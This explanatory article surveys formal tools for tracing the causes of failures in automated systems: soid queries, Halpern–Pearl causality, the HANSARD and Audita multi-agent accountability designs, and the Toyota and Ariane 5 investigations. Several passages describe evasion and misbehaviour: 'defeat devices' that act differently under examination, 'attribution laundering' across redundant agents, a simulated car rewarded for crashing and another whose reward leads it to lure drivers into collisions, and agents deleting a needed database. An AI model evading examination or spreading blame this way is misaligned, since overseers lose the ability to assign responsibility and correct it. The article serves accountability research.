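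The cars can be told apart by the second and third rows together, but the third row differs slightly from the question about luring. It leaves the signal free as well as the position, so the standard car might also have stayed still. The measured pattern is therefore (yes, yes), (no, no) and (no, yes), rather than the original argument's (yes, no), (no, no) and (no, yes). The third row is also a "might" query, so it proves only that the pathological car stays still in at least one scenario, which is weaker evidence of a trap than staying still in all of them. In *soid*, a 2024 paper about the tool, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues accordingly ask only whether the car might have waited.

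Most answers arrived within 20 seconds. The question about a range of positions took much longer, and most of the extra time went into symbolic execution. However, the "no" for the impatient car covers every position between 1.0 and 1.5 that the program can represent, far more than anyone could simulate one by one. The third car doubled the time but added no paths, because the controllers' decisions did not depend on it.

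Before deployment, proving that something always holds is usually much harder than finding one example. Judson and colleagues report that the two took nearly the same time here, which they attribute to the narrow scenarios that a log makes possible. This is accurate for the short queries, but for the range of positions, checking whether the pathological car would always move took 166 seconds, while checking whether it might stay still took 280.

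Judson and colleagues also sketch a case, which they did not run, where the queries help divide responsibility between two systems. A truck hides a pedestrian from an automated car. A roadside system that manages the junction misidentifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. The investigator asks whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the responsibility lies with the roadside system. If both are no, the warning made little difference, and the car's decisions are the problem.

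### A bug outside the decision tree

The second test program estimates whether a patient has a high risk of diabetes. It calculates the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, and passes it with other data to a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in a classification. The program is written for kilograms and metres, but the system around it supplies pounds and inches. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a body mass index of about 36. The program calculates 0.05, and the tree classifies a high-risk patient as low risk.

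The tree is correct, and so is the program if its inputs are in metric units. Judson and colleagues chose the example because many methods for explaining automated decisions examine only the trained model, here the tree, and would find nothing wrong. soid runs the whole program, including the calculation that feeds the tree. It confirmed the low-risk result in 0.8 seconds and established in 4 seconds that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result.

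Judson and colleagues take these two answers to show that the weight was a cause of the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to it. The first conclusion is sound, but a "yes" is not enough to support the second. A program with correct units would probably give the same answer, because almost any low-risk patient becomes a high-risk one at some weight. The solver's example is more revealing. A person 70 inches tall would have to weigh 147,000 pounds for the program to calculate a body mass index of 30. An investigator who saw a weight like that would soon check the units, and could confirm the bug by entering the same patient's height and weight in metric units.

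### What the method needs

The tested programs were small. The cars drove in a simulator with a simple junction, and no query involved more than 19 paths. Modern self-driving software relies on deep neural networks, which soid does not support. Judson and colleagues leave that support to future work and suggest that existing solvers for neural networks could provide it.

An investigator also needs whoever controls the code to hand it over. As with the elimination argument, the log has to be authentic and the code has to be the version that ran. Judson and colleagues also warn of "defeat devices", software that behaves differently under examination than in use. Soid assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. A program that draws random numbers breaks this assumption unless those numbers are in the log and are included in the query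 as inputs.

An investigator still has to ask the right questions. The two questions about the three cars work well because the researchers had trained the cars and knew which possibilities to distinguish. Suppose a fourth car is built to drive carefully, but a bug makes its software read every signal as a right turn. A different signal would not have kept it still, and it would not have waited with a clear junction ahead, so its answers are (no, no), the same as the impatient car's. To tell the two apart, an investigator could ask whether the car would still have moved off with a stationary vehicle directly in front of it, but only someone who suspected a fault would think to ask that.

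The solver can also return scenarios that could never have happened. Judson and colleagues let the investigator change the inputs at the critical moment without checking that the preceding events could have led to them. A single impossible scenario, such as one in which a car jumps ten metres between two log entries, is enough to change a "would" answer from yes to no. The investigator then has to add a constraint that rules it out and ask again.

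Some tools look for the revealing scenario automatically, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the right question. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a check on language models that sort money-laundering alerts. The check searches for the smallest plausible change to an alert that would reverse the model's decision, which tests whether the reasons the model gave mattered. But if the search finds nothing, such a change may still exist, whereas a "no" from soid covers every scenario in the query. Judson and colleagues kept automation in soid to a minimum so that people without technical training could follow how each answer relates to its question. They also built a graphical interface in which a user picks the moment on a slider and changes the scenario through menus.

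Solvers can also check a written justification for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses one to test whether the stated reasons for granting or refusing a benefit are consistent with the statute. If they are not, the solver identifies the legal rules that conflict. An inconsistency shows only that the justification fails, and the decision may still be correct. A justification can also be consistent with the statute but unrelated to how the program reached its decision. An investigator needs to query the program to find out whether this is the case.

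### Reading purpose from behaviour

The law often punishes deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Their approach is functionalist, meaning that it defines purpose by patterns of behaviour and leaves open whether a program has intentions as a person does. In their account, courts already treat people in much the same way. A court cannot observe what a defendant was thinking, so it asks whether the facts are consistent with the defendant having acted on purpose.

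A court might not accept the comparison. Behaviour that is consistent with a purpose may have other explanations, as the car with the faulty signal reader shows. A court can also assume that a human defendant has purposes, and only has to establish which one the defendant acted on. Legal scholars are still debating such questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) has a section on evaluating the mental states of AI systems, and Slosser and Olsen (2025) take the position stated in their title, *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*.

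A related method replaces yes-or-no answers with a score. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that builds on a 2023 paper he wrote with Judson and others, compares a car's chance of hitting a pedestrian with two extremes: the chance if the car did everything possible to hit the pedestrian (P_max) and the chance if it did everything possible to avoid it (P_min). With P for the actual car's chance, the thesis defines:

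- *agency* = P_max − P_min
- *intention quotient* = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the extremes are 0.6 and 0.1 and the actual car's chance is 0.5, the agency is 0.5 and the intention quotient is 0.8. The car behaves much more like one trying to hit the pedestrian than like one trying to avoid it. Agency measures how much the car's choices mattered. On sheet ice, where even the most careful car would probably hit the pedestrian, agency is close to zero and a high quotient means little.

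Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated collision on a wet road, where a parked truck blocked the view. He had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. For the recorded run, the intention quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, which was too low for a conclusion. The method then generated variations with a different puddle, a more or less hesitant pedestrian, or no truck. Across all 21 runs, the quotient exceeded 0.75 and the agency exceeded 0.5, which counts as evidence of intentional behaviour under the method.

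Unlike soid, this method takes outcomes into account. However, it needs a model of how the car, the road and the pedestrian behave, and its scores are only as good as that model. Cano Córdoba also calls his own thresholds arbitrary and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal than in civil cases. He acknowledges that a car acting at random could score highly by chance.

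Training records would be more direct evidence about the pathological car, because its developers rewarded it for crashing. An investigator who could obtain the code might obtain those records as well. Behavioural evidence matters more when the records show nothing suspicious. Suppose a company rewards its cars only for short journeys, and one of them learns to lure other drivers into junctions because a collision there ends the journey early. The two queries would give (no, yes), although nobody at the company wanted a crash. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should weigh such behaviour against documents that show the company intended the opposite.

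## Can the cause of a failure be proved?

soid can prove that a program would have decided differently if its inputs had been different. Whether the decision caused the harm is a further question. To prove an answer, an investigator needs a precise definition of cause and a model of how the harm depended on earlier events. The definition has to cover actual causes, which brought about one particular outcome. "Worn brakes caused this crash" is a claim about an actual cause, while "worn brakes cause crashes" describes a general tendency.

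### Two agents and one deletion

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The worn brakes pass this test easily, since the car would have stopped in time with brakes that slowed it at 4 m/s².

Suppose that two AI agents, A and B, look after a company's servers, and at midnight the servers delete any data that either agent has marked for deletion. One evening both agents mark the customer database, which the company still needs. Either mark alone would have been enough to delete it, so neither agent passes the but-for test, even though the database would have survived if both had left it alone. The crash in which weak brakes and an unusually hard stop were each sufficient has the same structure.

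The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. They describe a situation by variables and equations. Let a = 1 if A marked the database, b = 1 if B marked it and d = 1 if the server deleted it. The equation is d = max(a, b), and on the evening in question all three variables were 1. A set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

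- **AC1:** X and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** The outcome would have been different if X had been different, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions of the definition differ in which values AC2 allows for the other variables. The original allows values they did not actually have, so we may suppose that B left the database alone. The database then remains if A also leaves it alone, and is deleted if A marks it. A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. AC2 also has a sufficiency clause, which requires that with A's mark in place, the deletion still follows in the supposed situation even if we return other variables to their actual values.

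Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. B did mark the database, so if B's mark is held in place, the server deletes the database whatever A does. Only changing both marks saves it, so the cause is the pair, and each agent is part of a cause. Halpern sees this as an advantage because the definition now distinguishes this case from one in which the server requires both marks, where each agent would be a cause by itself.

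The answer changes again if the server deletes data immediately and A's command arrives first, so that there is nothing left for B's command to delete. The equation d = max(a, b) describes both this case and the original, so we need two more variables to record whether each command deleted the database. B's command did not, so we may hold that fact fixed. If we then remove A's command, the database survives, so A is a cause. Removing B's command makes no difference whichever actual values we hold fixed, so B is not a cause. An investigator can reach this result only if the log records which command deleted the database, as well as who sent each command.

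In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event in question. For each of the two agents, k is 1, so the degree is 1/2. If ten agents had all marked the database, it would be 1/10. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates the measure with elections. If a candidate wins 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. Those six degrees total 6, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

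Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows. Suppose B thought there was a 20 per cent chance that A would also mark the database. B's degree of responsibility would be 1 if A did not and 1/2 if A did, so B's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but an investigator could not get the 20 per cent figure from the log alone.

### Finding causes with a solver

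Hardware engineers already use these definitions. When a model checker finds a counterexample, the engineer may face a long table of signals that change over time. Chockler describes how IBM's verification platform RuleBase puts red dots on the values that made the specification false. Finding these values requires only the specification and the counterexample, so it stays fast for large designs. The dots show where the specification failed, but the engineer still has to find out why the circuit produced those values.

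Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, search for the events that led a system to fail. They start from a collection of recorded or simulated runs and write the first two Halpern–Pearl conditions as logical constraints, with the cause as the unknown. An SMT solver then looks for a cause that was present in a failed run but absent from a comparable run that did not fail. They omit the minimality condition, AC3, so the cause they find may include irrelevant events.

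A large collection of runs can overwhelm the solver. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour therefore group similar states together and search the smaller model first. If the solver finds no cause there, they split a group and search again. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, extend the method to systems that involve chance and give an example. A car starts in a valley and fails if it stops before reaching a flag on the hill. Their first model puts three of the car's possible states into one group:

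1. The states in the group carry different risks, so the solver can only calculate limits. The probability of passing through the group and then failing is at least 0.1, and the probability of failing without entering it is at most 0.15.
2. Since 0.1 is less than 0.15, the solver cannot establish that the group is a cause. The method splits it into its three states.
3. In one of these, the car is at position 0.3, moving at 0.01 and still accelerating. The probability of passing through this state and failing is 0.345, against 0.15 for failing without it. The state therefore counts as a cause.

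Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause the solver finds in the grouped model is also a cause in the full one. But the comparison in the example can mislead, because it depends on how often runs pass through a state. Suppose 90 per cent of runs pass through a state and a fifth of those fail, while all the other runs fail. The probability that a run passes through the state and fails is 0.18, and the probability that it avoids the state and fails is 0.10. The comparison would therefore count the state as a cause of failure, even though avoiding it makes failure five times as likely.

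In 2024, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour tested the original method on the mountain car, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The 2025 version covers the same three systems, and grouping states made its search up to 95 per cent more efficient. The simulators have no built-in randomness, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise and generated the probabilities at random. Their experiments show how fast the method is, but the causes they found depend partly on those invented probabilities.

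### What exactly has the solver proved?

The solver proves a statement about the runs in the collection. Suppose a lander with controller X tilts too far and crashes. In a comparable run, controller Y tilts less and lands safely. The solver can report X's tilt as the cause, but Y may also have braked earlier. X might have crashed even with the smaller tilt, because it would still have made all the later decisions. In one comparison in the 2024 lunar-lander study, the successful run came from a different controller.

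Such a result can still help an engineer by showing that another controller landed and identifying one difference between the two runs. But it does not prove what X, the failed controller, would have done after a smaller tilt. To find that out, an investigator must restore the simulation to the moment before the tilt, force the smaller tilt and let X continue. If X's decisions or the simulated weather vary at random, one run would not be enough.

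The method also lets the investigator list variables that must follow the same course in both runs. The list is empty in the example with the car and the flag. An investigator of a real crash would probably want to include the wind and the fuel level, but each added variable leaves fewer runs to compare.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, avoid the problem of mixed controllers by rerunning the controller that failed in altered surroundings. In their main example, a neural network steers a car along a track and hits one of several round obstacles. They look for a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash. An earlier method could only remove obstacles, but theirs can also move them, so it can account for how far an obstacle would have to move for the car to avoid the crash. If moving one obstacle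 10 centimetres is enough but another has to move 5 metres, an engineer can learn more from the first about how narrowly the controller failed.

These runs test the controller that failed, but only at the obstacle positions someone tried. One soid proof can cover a whole range of positions, but soid does not support neural networks. An investigator using these tools on a neural controller must therefore choose between trying individual scenes on the controller that failed and proving something about a collection of runs that may include other controllers.

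### Replaying a group of agents

The company with the deleted database may also have to consider whether the agents, or someone who manipulated them, created the redundancy deliberately. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) use the term *attribution laundering* for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. HANSARD is a design for investigating groups of AI agents. It relies on replay and on sealed logs that the agents cannot alter.

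An investigator first replays the event with one agent suppressed and the others free to react. The agent's *effect*, v, is the resulting fall in the probability of harm. Suppose agent B marks a database for deletion only if agent A has not already done so. In the original event, A marked the database and B did nothing. When the investigator suppresses A, B marks the database instead, and it is still deleted, so v(A) is 0.

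The investigator then pins B's behaviour, forcing B to do in the replay what it did on the day, which was nothing. With A suppressed and B pinned, the database survives. The *contingent effect* of A is therefore 1, and A is an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition. The investigator also reports having had to pin one agent.

Language models may respond differently each time, so the investigator repeats the replays. If the database disappears in 98 of 100 replays with B pinned, but only 3 of 100 when A is also suppressed, the estimated effect is 0.95. HANSARD counts A as a cause if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval exceeds a threshold the investigator declared. This is statistical evidence rather than proof, and Sardianos and colleagues state that the causes HANSARD reports are not certificates.

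Pinning does not help if both agents marked the database. B's recorded behaviour now includes the mark, so the database disappears whether or not the investigator suppresses A. For this case HANSARD has the *synergy residual*:

ρ = (v(all) − the sum of the agents' individual effects) / v(all)

Here v(all) is the effect of suppressing all the agents together. The next table compares three cases. The third adds an agent C that must unlock the server before anyone can mark data.

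| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) | v(all) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mark is enough | 0 | 0 | no C | 1 | 1 |
| The server requires both marks | 1 | 1 | no C | 1 | −1 |
| C unlocks the server, then either mark is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A residual near 1 means that the combination of agents produced the harm and no single agent was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues read a residual of zero or below as a sign that individual agents could have averted the harm. That is true of C, but A and B are as redundant as before, and the residual no longer shows it. Someone could therefore hide the redundancy by adding an indispensable agent. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases.

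HANSARD would also report each agent's Shapley value, which could expose the trick. To calculate it, the investigator imagines suppressing the agents one after another, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the share of orders in which suppressing it finally averts the harm. With C involved, A and B receive 1/6 each and C receives 2/3. Since A and B had individual effects of 0, their positive values show that they mattered in combination.

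Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a system, and report no implementation or experiments. They consider the validity of replay the largest gap. If a provider changes a rented model without notice, the investigator may be unable to reproduce the agents' behaviour at all. Redundancy can also have an innocent purpose, because engineers often install several interchangeable agents to keep the service running if one fails.

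Du and Chen (2026) have built and tested Audita, a system with a similar purpose. Sardianos and colleagues say 1/(1 + k) does not apply under the modified definition, because k counts events changed from their actual values and the definition forbids such changes. Du and Chen instead divide 1 by the number of events in the cause plus the number held fixed. For the pair of agents this gives 1/(2 + 0), so each again has a degree of 1/2. Audita then replays the event without the suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

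Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models that solve school mathematics problems together, and on simulated robot accidents. On the mathematics problems, the average error in Audita's degrees of responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita assigned responsibility to no one, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt allowed the answer "none".

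However, the correct answers in the mathematics test come from Chockler and Halpern's definition, combined with a list of duties for each agent. The low error therefore shows that Audita applies this definition accurately, not that the definition is right. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

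### Disputes over the model

Every result so far depends on equations that someone chose. Kacianka (2022), in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, drew a causal model of the Tempe crash and found three ways to read it: the safety driver could take over the car directly, the software controlled how much influence she had, or she had no influence. If she had none, her inattention cannot have caused the crash. A causal proof would be valid under any of these readings, even though at most one describes the car.

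A written model of a failure shows people exactly where they disagree about its cause. For example, engineers could test whether the driver's brake pedal overrides the software, then discard any model that the test contradicts. Kacianka also uses such models to prove that particular people or companies did not cause an outcome. This can be easier than finding the full cause, because it only requires showing that nothing they did could have influenced the outcome in the model.

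Even a correct set of equations may not establish what caused a failure. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into unpoisoned coffee. The drinker survives, and would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote. The equation has the same form as the one for the two agents, with "antidote" and "no poison" in place of the two marks, yet most people would hesitate to say that the antidote helped cause the survival. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concludes that causality must involve more than the equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so that possibility carries less weight. An investigator who uses this theory has to decide what is normal for an AI agent, which may be hard when the agent has been in use for only a few weeks.

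Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one. The choice of definition can greatly affect how responsibility is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) examines simulated players of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for two properties that the modified definition violates changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method of attribution.

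**Computation** is another obstacle. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If an investigator wants to test one agent in a group of 20, there are 524,288 ways to choose which of the other 19 to pin, and testing each choice 100 times would take more than 52 million replays. Pinning no more than two agents at a time leaves 191 choices, or 19,100 replays. HANSARD uses a limit of this kind, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out the agent as a cause. Chockler reports that calculating every degree of responsibility is impractical for all but very small systems, but that searching for only the most influential causes is manageable on real ones.

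### Do people agree with the formulas?

A court may be reluctant to rely on a measure that contradicts people's judgements of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgements. However, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in 2010 that Chockler and Halpern's account predicted people's judgements better than competing models did. Both findings can be true, since the best available model may still often be wrong.

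People also consider things the formulas leave out. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human instructed an AI to hack bank accounts or the AI instructed the human. When the instructions left little freedom, participants considered the human more of a cause in both roles. When the instructions left more freedom, participants blamed whoever did the hacking. In a model where the crime requires both the instruction and the act, each is a but-for cause with a degree of 1, regardless of who performs it.

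This is a serious objection to using the degree as a verdict, but a weaker one to using the facts behind it. A judge who disagrees that each agent bears half the responsibility may still want to know that the database would have survived only if both had left it alone. HANSARD and Audita both leave the verdict to people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends human control and warns that counterfactual reasoning "tests an attribution without proving it".

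### Causes in the organisation

Accident investigators have a different complaint, that causal models of machines stop too early. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that knowing which machine caused an outcome is often not enough, because nobody can reasonably punish a machine. The investigator also has to identify the people or institutions that can be held accountable for the outcome.

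The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further, arguing that chains of events are a poor way to explain accidents in complex systems, where the combination of components may be dangerous even if each one works as specified. She treats safety as a problem of control. The investigator examines every level that was supposed to keep the system safe, from the software to the managers and the regulator, and asks why its controls were inadequate. In Tempe, the investigator would ask why Uber supervised its operators poorly and what information its managers had about the risk.

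Peter Ladkin's *Why-Because Analysis* applies the idea of causes to the whole accident. Investigators start with the harm and draw a graph linking each event or condition to the factors behind it. They apply the but-for test to each link. They also check whether the listed factors together were enough to produce the result, and if not, they look for what is missing. In Tempe, one branch might run from the collision to the operator's failure to brake, then to her looking down, then to the lack of supervision. The graph can include management decisions as well as software faults, but no solver can establish that better supervision would have kept her eyes on the road.

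Halpern and Pearl's definition allows organisational causes. Kacianka's model of the Tempe crash, for example, includes Uber and Volvo as well as the driver. In the database example, let p = 1 if the company allows deletions without human approval, and 0 otherwise. If we assume a human would have refused, the equation becomes d = p × max(a, b). The company's policy is then a but-for cause, although neither agent is. An investigator who modelled only the agents would have missed the one change that could have prevented the loss by itself. To test the assumption, the investigator could check how often the company's staff refuse the requests they do review. If they approve almost everything, the missing approval step probably made little difference.

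## What did proofs and safety documents contribute to past accident investigations?

soid has run only on small programs, and nobody has built HANSARD. Accident investigators have had to explain much larger systems, using whatever code, logs and documents the manufacturers could supply. Four well-documented cases concern a car's throttle, a rocket, an airliner and a military aircraft. A fifth began with an airliner incident in 2025. None of these systems contained a learned component, so the cases also give a standard against which to compare neural networks.

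### NASA and the Toyota throttle

From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle of its Camry with sensors, a motor and software. Between 2000 and 2010, US drivers filed 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) presents the results of a ten-month study, in which the software team had four months to do its work.

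Toyota had design documents, coding rules and a record of extensive testing, including 35 million miles of driving between 2005 and 2010. That was probably too little driving to include an unintended acceleration, since drivers typically reported about one per 1.4 billion miles. If that were the true rate, the tests would have had about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one, and even at ten times that rate the chance would be only 22 per cent. Toyota may also have had no safety case. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) notes that NASA disclosed no written safety argument from Toyota. Koopman had testified against the company as an expert witness.

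NASA's software engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied, and held four scheduled meetings a day with Toyota's engineers. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code for the 2005 Camry in three ways:

- **Static analysers** search code for suspicious patterns without running it. One issued 418 warnings and another more than 2,000, with little overlap between them. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that would lead to unintended acceleration.
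- **Matlab models** imitated functions such as cruise control and the processing of the pedal signal. The engineers ran these models through simulated trips and compared some of their results with those of Toyota's own code.
- **Spin**, a model checker, explored every run of six smaller models, each covering one part of the throttle software.

NASA's engineers would have preferred to check a single model of the whole throttle system against a specification such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the pedal". This would also have required a model of everything in the car and on the road that affects the software's inputs. Manufacturers often have such a model, but Toyota's engineers said they had not used such simulations for this software, and NASA did not have time to build one. The team therefore chose the parts that read the sensors and those that drive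 the motor, where an error seemed most likely to open the throttle unnoticed.

### A proof about interrupts

The Camry's main processor switches between many tasks, and an urgent task can interrupt another at any moment. If one task has read half of a shared number when another interrupts and changes it, the first ends up with half of the old number and half of the new one. To prevent this, a program can switch interrupts off before using shared data and switch them back on afterward.

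In Toyota's code, a function that had switched interrupts off sometimes called another that did the same. If the inner function switched interrupts on again when it finished, the outer one would keep running without its protection. To prevent this, each function saves the current setting before switching interrupts off, and at the end switches them on only if the saved setting was on.

NASA's Spin model contains two tasks, each of which takes these steps:

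1. Save the setting as copy 1 and switch interrupts off.
2. Save the setting as copy 2 and switch interrupts off again, as a nested function would.
3. Add one to a shared counter, check that the counter is exactly 1, and subtract one.
4. Leave the inner function. Copy 2 shows that interrupts were already off, so leave them off, and check that they are.
5. Leave the outer function. Copy 1 shows that interrupts were on, so switch them on.
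6. When neither task can go any further, check that the counter is 0 and interrupts are on.

If both tasks could be in the protected section at once, the counter would reach 2 and the check in step 3 would fail. In a fraction of a second, Spin tried every way the two tasks' steps can interleave and found no violation. If the inner function had always switched interrupts on again, the check in step 4 would have failed, and Spin would have returned the sequence of steps as a counterexample.

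This is a proof, but it covers only data that the programmers protected in this way. NASA counted 865 uses of the method and more than 11,000 shared variables that tasks could change. Toyota said that its engineers had checked access to the variables by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks. It inspected a small random sample instead and found no errors in it. The proof also assumes that the memory keeps whatever the program writes to it.

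The six models gave mixed results:

| Part of the software or electronics | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Switching interrupts off and on | verified | covers only data protected in this way |
| Chip that drives the throttle motor | verified | one extra check failed |
| Reading the gear and brake-light switches | verified | none reported |
| Converting sensor signals to numbers | possible problem | only if tasks run very late |
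| Timing the signals to the throttle motor | possible problem | only if tasks run very late |
| Learning the pedal's rest position | inconclusive | no realistic model of the inputs |

In several places the conclusion depended on Toyota's explanations. The failed check on the motor chip concerned a circuit that could enter an undefined state. Toyota's engineers replied that the design document showed the wrong type of circuit, and NASA dropped the point. The engineers also said that tasks could not run late enough to disturb the sensor readings, and would do no harm if they did. Spin did not prove these explanations, though they may well be correct.

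The pedal software learns which sensor voltage corresponds to a released pedal, and ignores sudden changes in case they are errors. In the pedal model, a real shift of 0.2 volts could make the software treat a released pedal as pressed by 5 degrees, or 13 per cent of its range, so the claim that a released pedal always counts as released was false. Toyota said that even a broken spring would shift the voltage by less than 0.152 volts, and NASA could not tell whether a real car would ever produce the necessary inputs. Nobody could look for past cases either, because the car kept no record of when the software had ignored a change. Scenarios that could never have happened are a difficulty for soid too.

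### "No evidence" and "no cause"

NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. It described two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. Two precisely matched faults in the pedal sensors could produce the same signals as a pressed pedal, or the main processor could malfunction in a way the monitoring system missed. NASA considered it unrealistic to try to prove that neither would ever happen, and wrote that the lack of proof that the electronics were at fault "does not vindicate the system".

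The public heard a stronger conclusion than the study reached. In the US Department of Transportation's announcement, NASA's lead engineer said his team had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said there was "no electronic-based cause". Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011), in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, point out that the study does not support LaHood's claim.

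They also object to how the investigators worked. In their account, NASA's team had no specialist in automotive engine control and relied heavily on Toyota's engineers. NHTSA used an analysis of warranty claims by Exponent, a firm that Toyota's lawyers had hired to defend the company in court, without naming Exponent as its source. Heavy redactions prevented outsiders from repeating the work. Some reliance on Toyota's engineers was unavoidable, because nobody can understand 280,000 lines of unfamiliar code, with comments in Japanese, without asking the people who wrote it. But investigators can test the most important answers, and in this case some of those answers were wrong.

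In 2013 Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines, testified against Toyota in a lawsuit over a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. His team had spent about 18 months with the source code. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, disputes several facts on which NASA had relied:

| | NASA's information | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | hardware corrects flipped bits | the 2005 model had no such hardware |
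| Critical variables | the software keeps a second copy | it kept only one copy of the throttle command |
| Stack | at most 41% full | up to 94% full, not counting recursion |
| Monitor chip | NASA did not receive its code | it misses some failures of the main processor |

The stack is the memory that holds data about unfinished function calls. If it overflows, it overwrites other data. According to Barr, Toyota's stack calculation had left out about 350 functions and the memory the operating system needs to switch between tasks. Recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, can fill the stack further.

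Barr argued that a single flipped bit could stop one of the processor's 24 tasks without stopping the others. He focused on one he called Task X, which turned the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle command. If Task X stopped, another task would hold the throttle at the last command, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. Task X also contained all five of the software's safety modes, so they would stop working too. In vehicle tests, the throttle stayed open for 30 seconds after Task X stopped. If the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped, the remaining safeguard acted only after the driver took that foot completely off the brake.

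These tests establish what happens if Task X dies, but not whether it died in the crash. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, which he blamed on Toyota's design because restarting the car removed any evidence of a software fault. He thought Task X had more likely than not died, citing the car's condition and a witness who described the driver using the brakes. Toyota blamed the driver, and its expert testified that no realistic fault could explain the crash. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Koopman reports that the company still disputed that its throttle system was flawed.

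Barr's findings leave the Spin proof about interrupts correct, but they undermine its assumption about memory. They also undermine NASA's broader argument, which counted memory protection among the car's defences. NASA could have listed this protection as an assumption and asked for the chip's specification. But checking could not have recovered data that the cars never recorded. The 2005 Camry stored no data from before a crash, and its main processor could restart in 94 milliseconds while the car was moving without leaving any sign in the event recorder.

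### Ariane 5 and an assumption from an older rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board reported about six weeks later. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes how the board worked backwards from the explosion. The rocket had destroyed itself because it was breaking apart, which happened because its engine nozzles had swivelled as far as they could. The nozzles had swivelled because both units that measured the rocket's position and movement had failed.

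*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the board's report (Lions, 1996), traces both failures to one instruction, which converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold, and the software responded to the error by shutting the unit down. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason.

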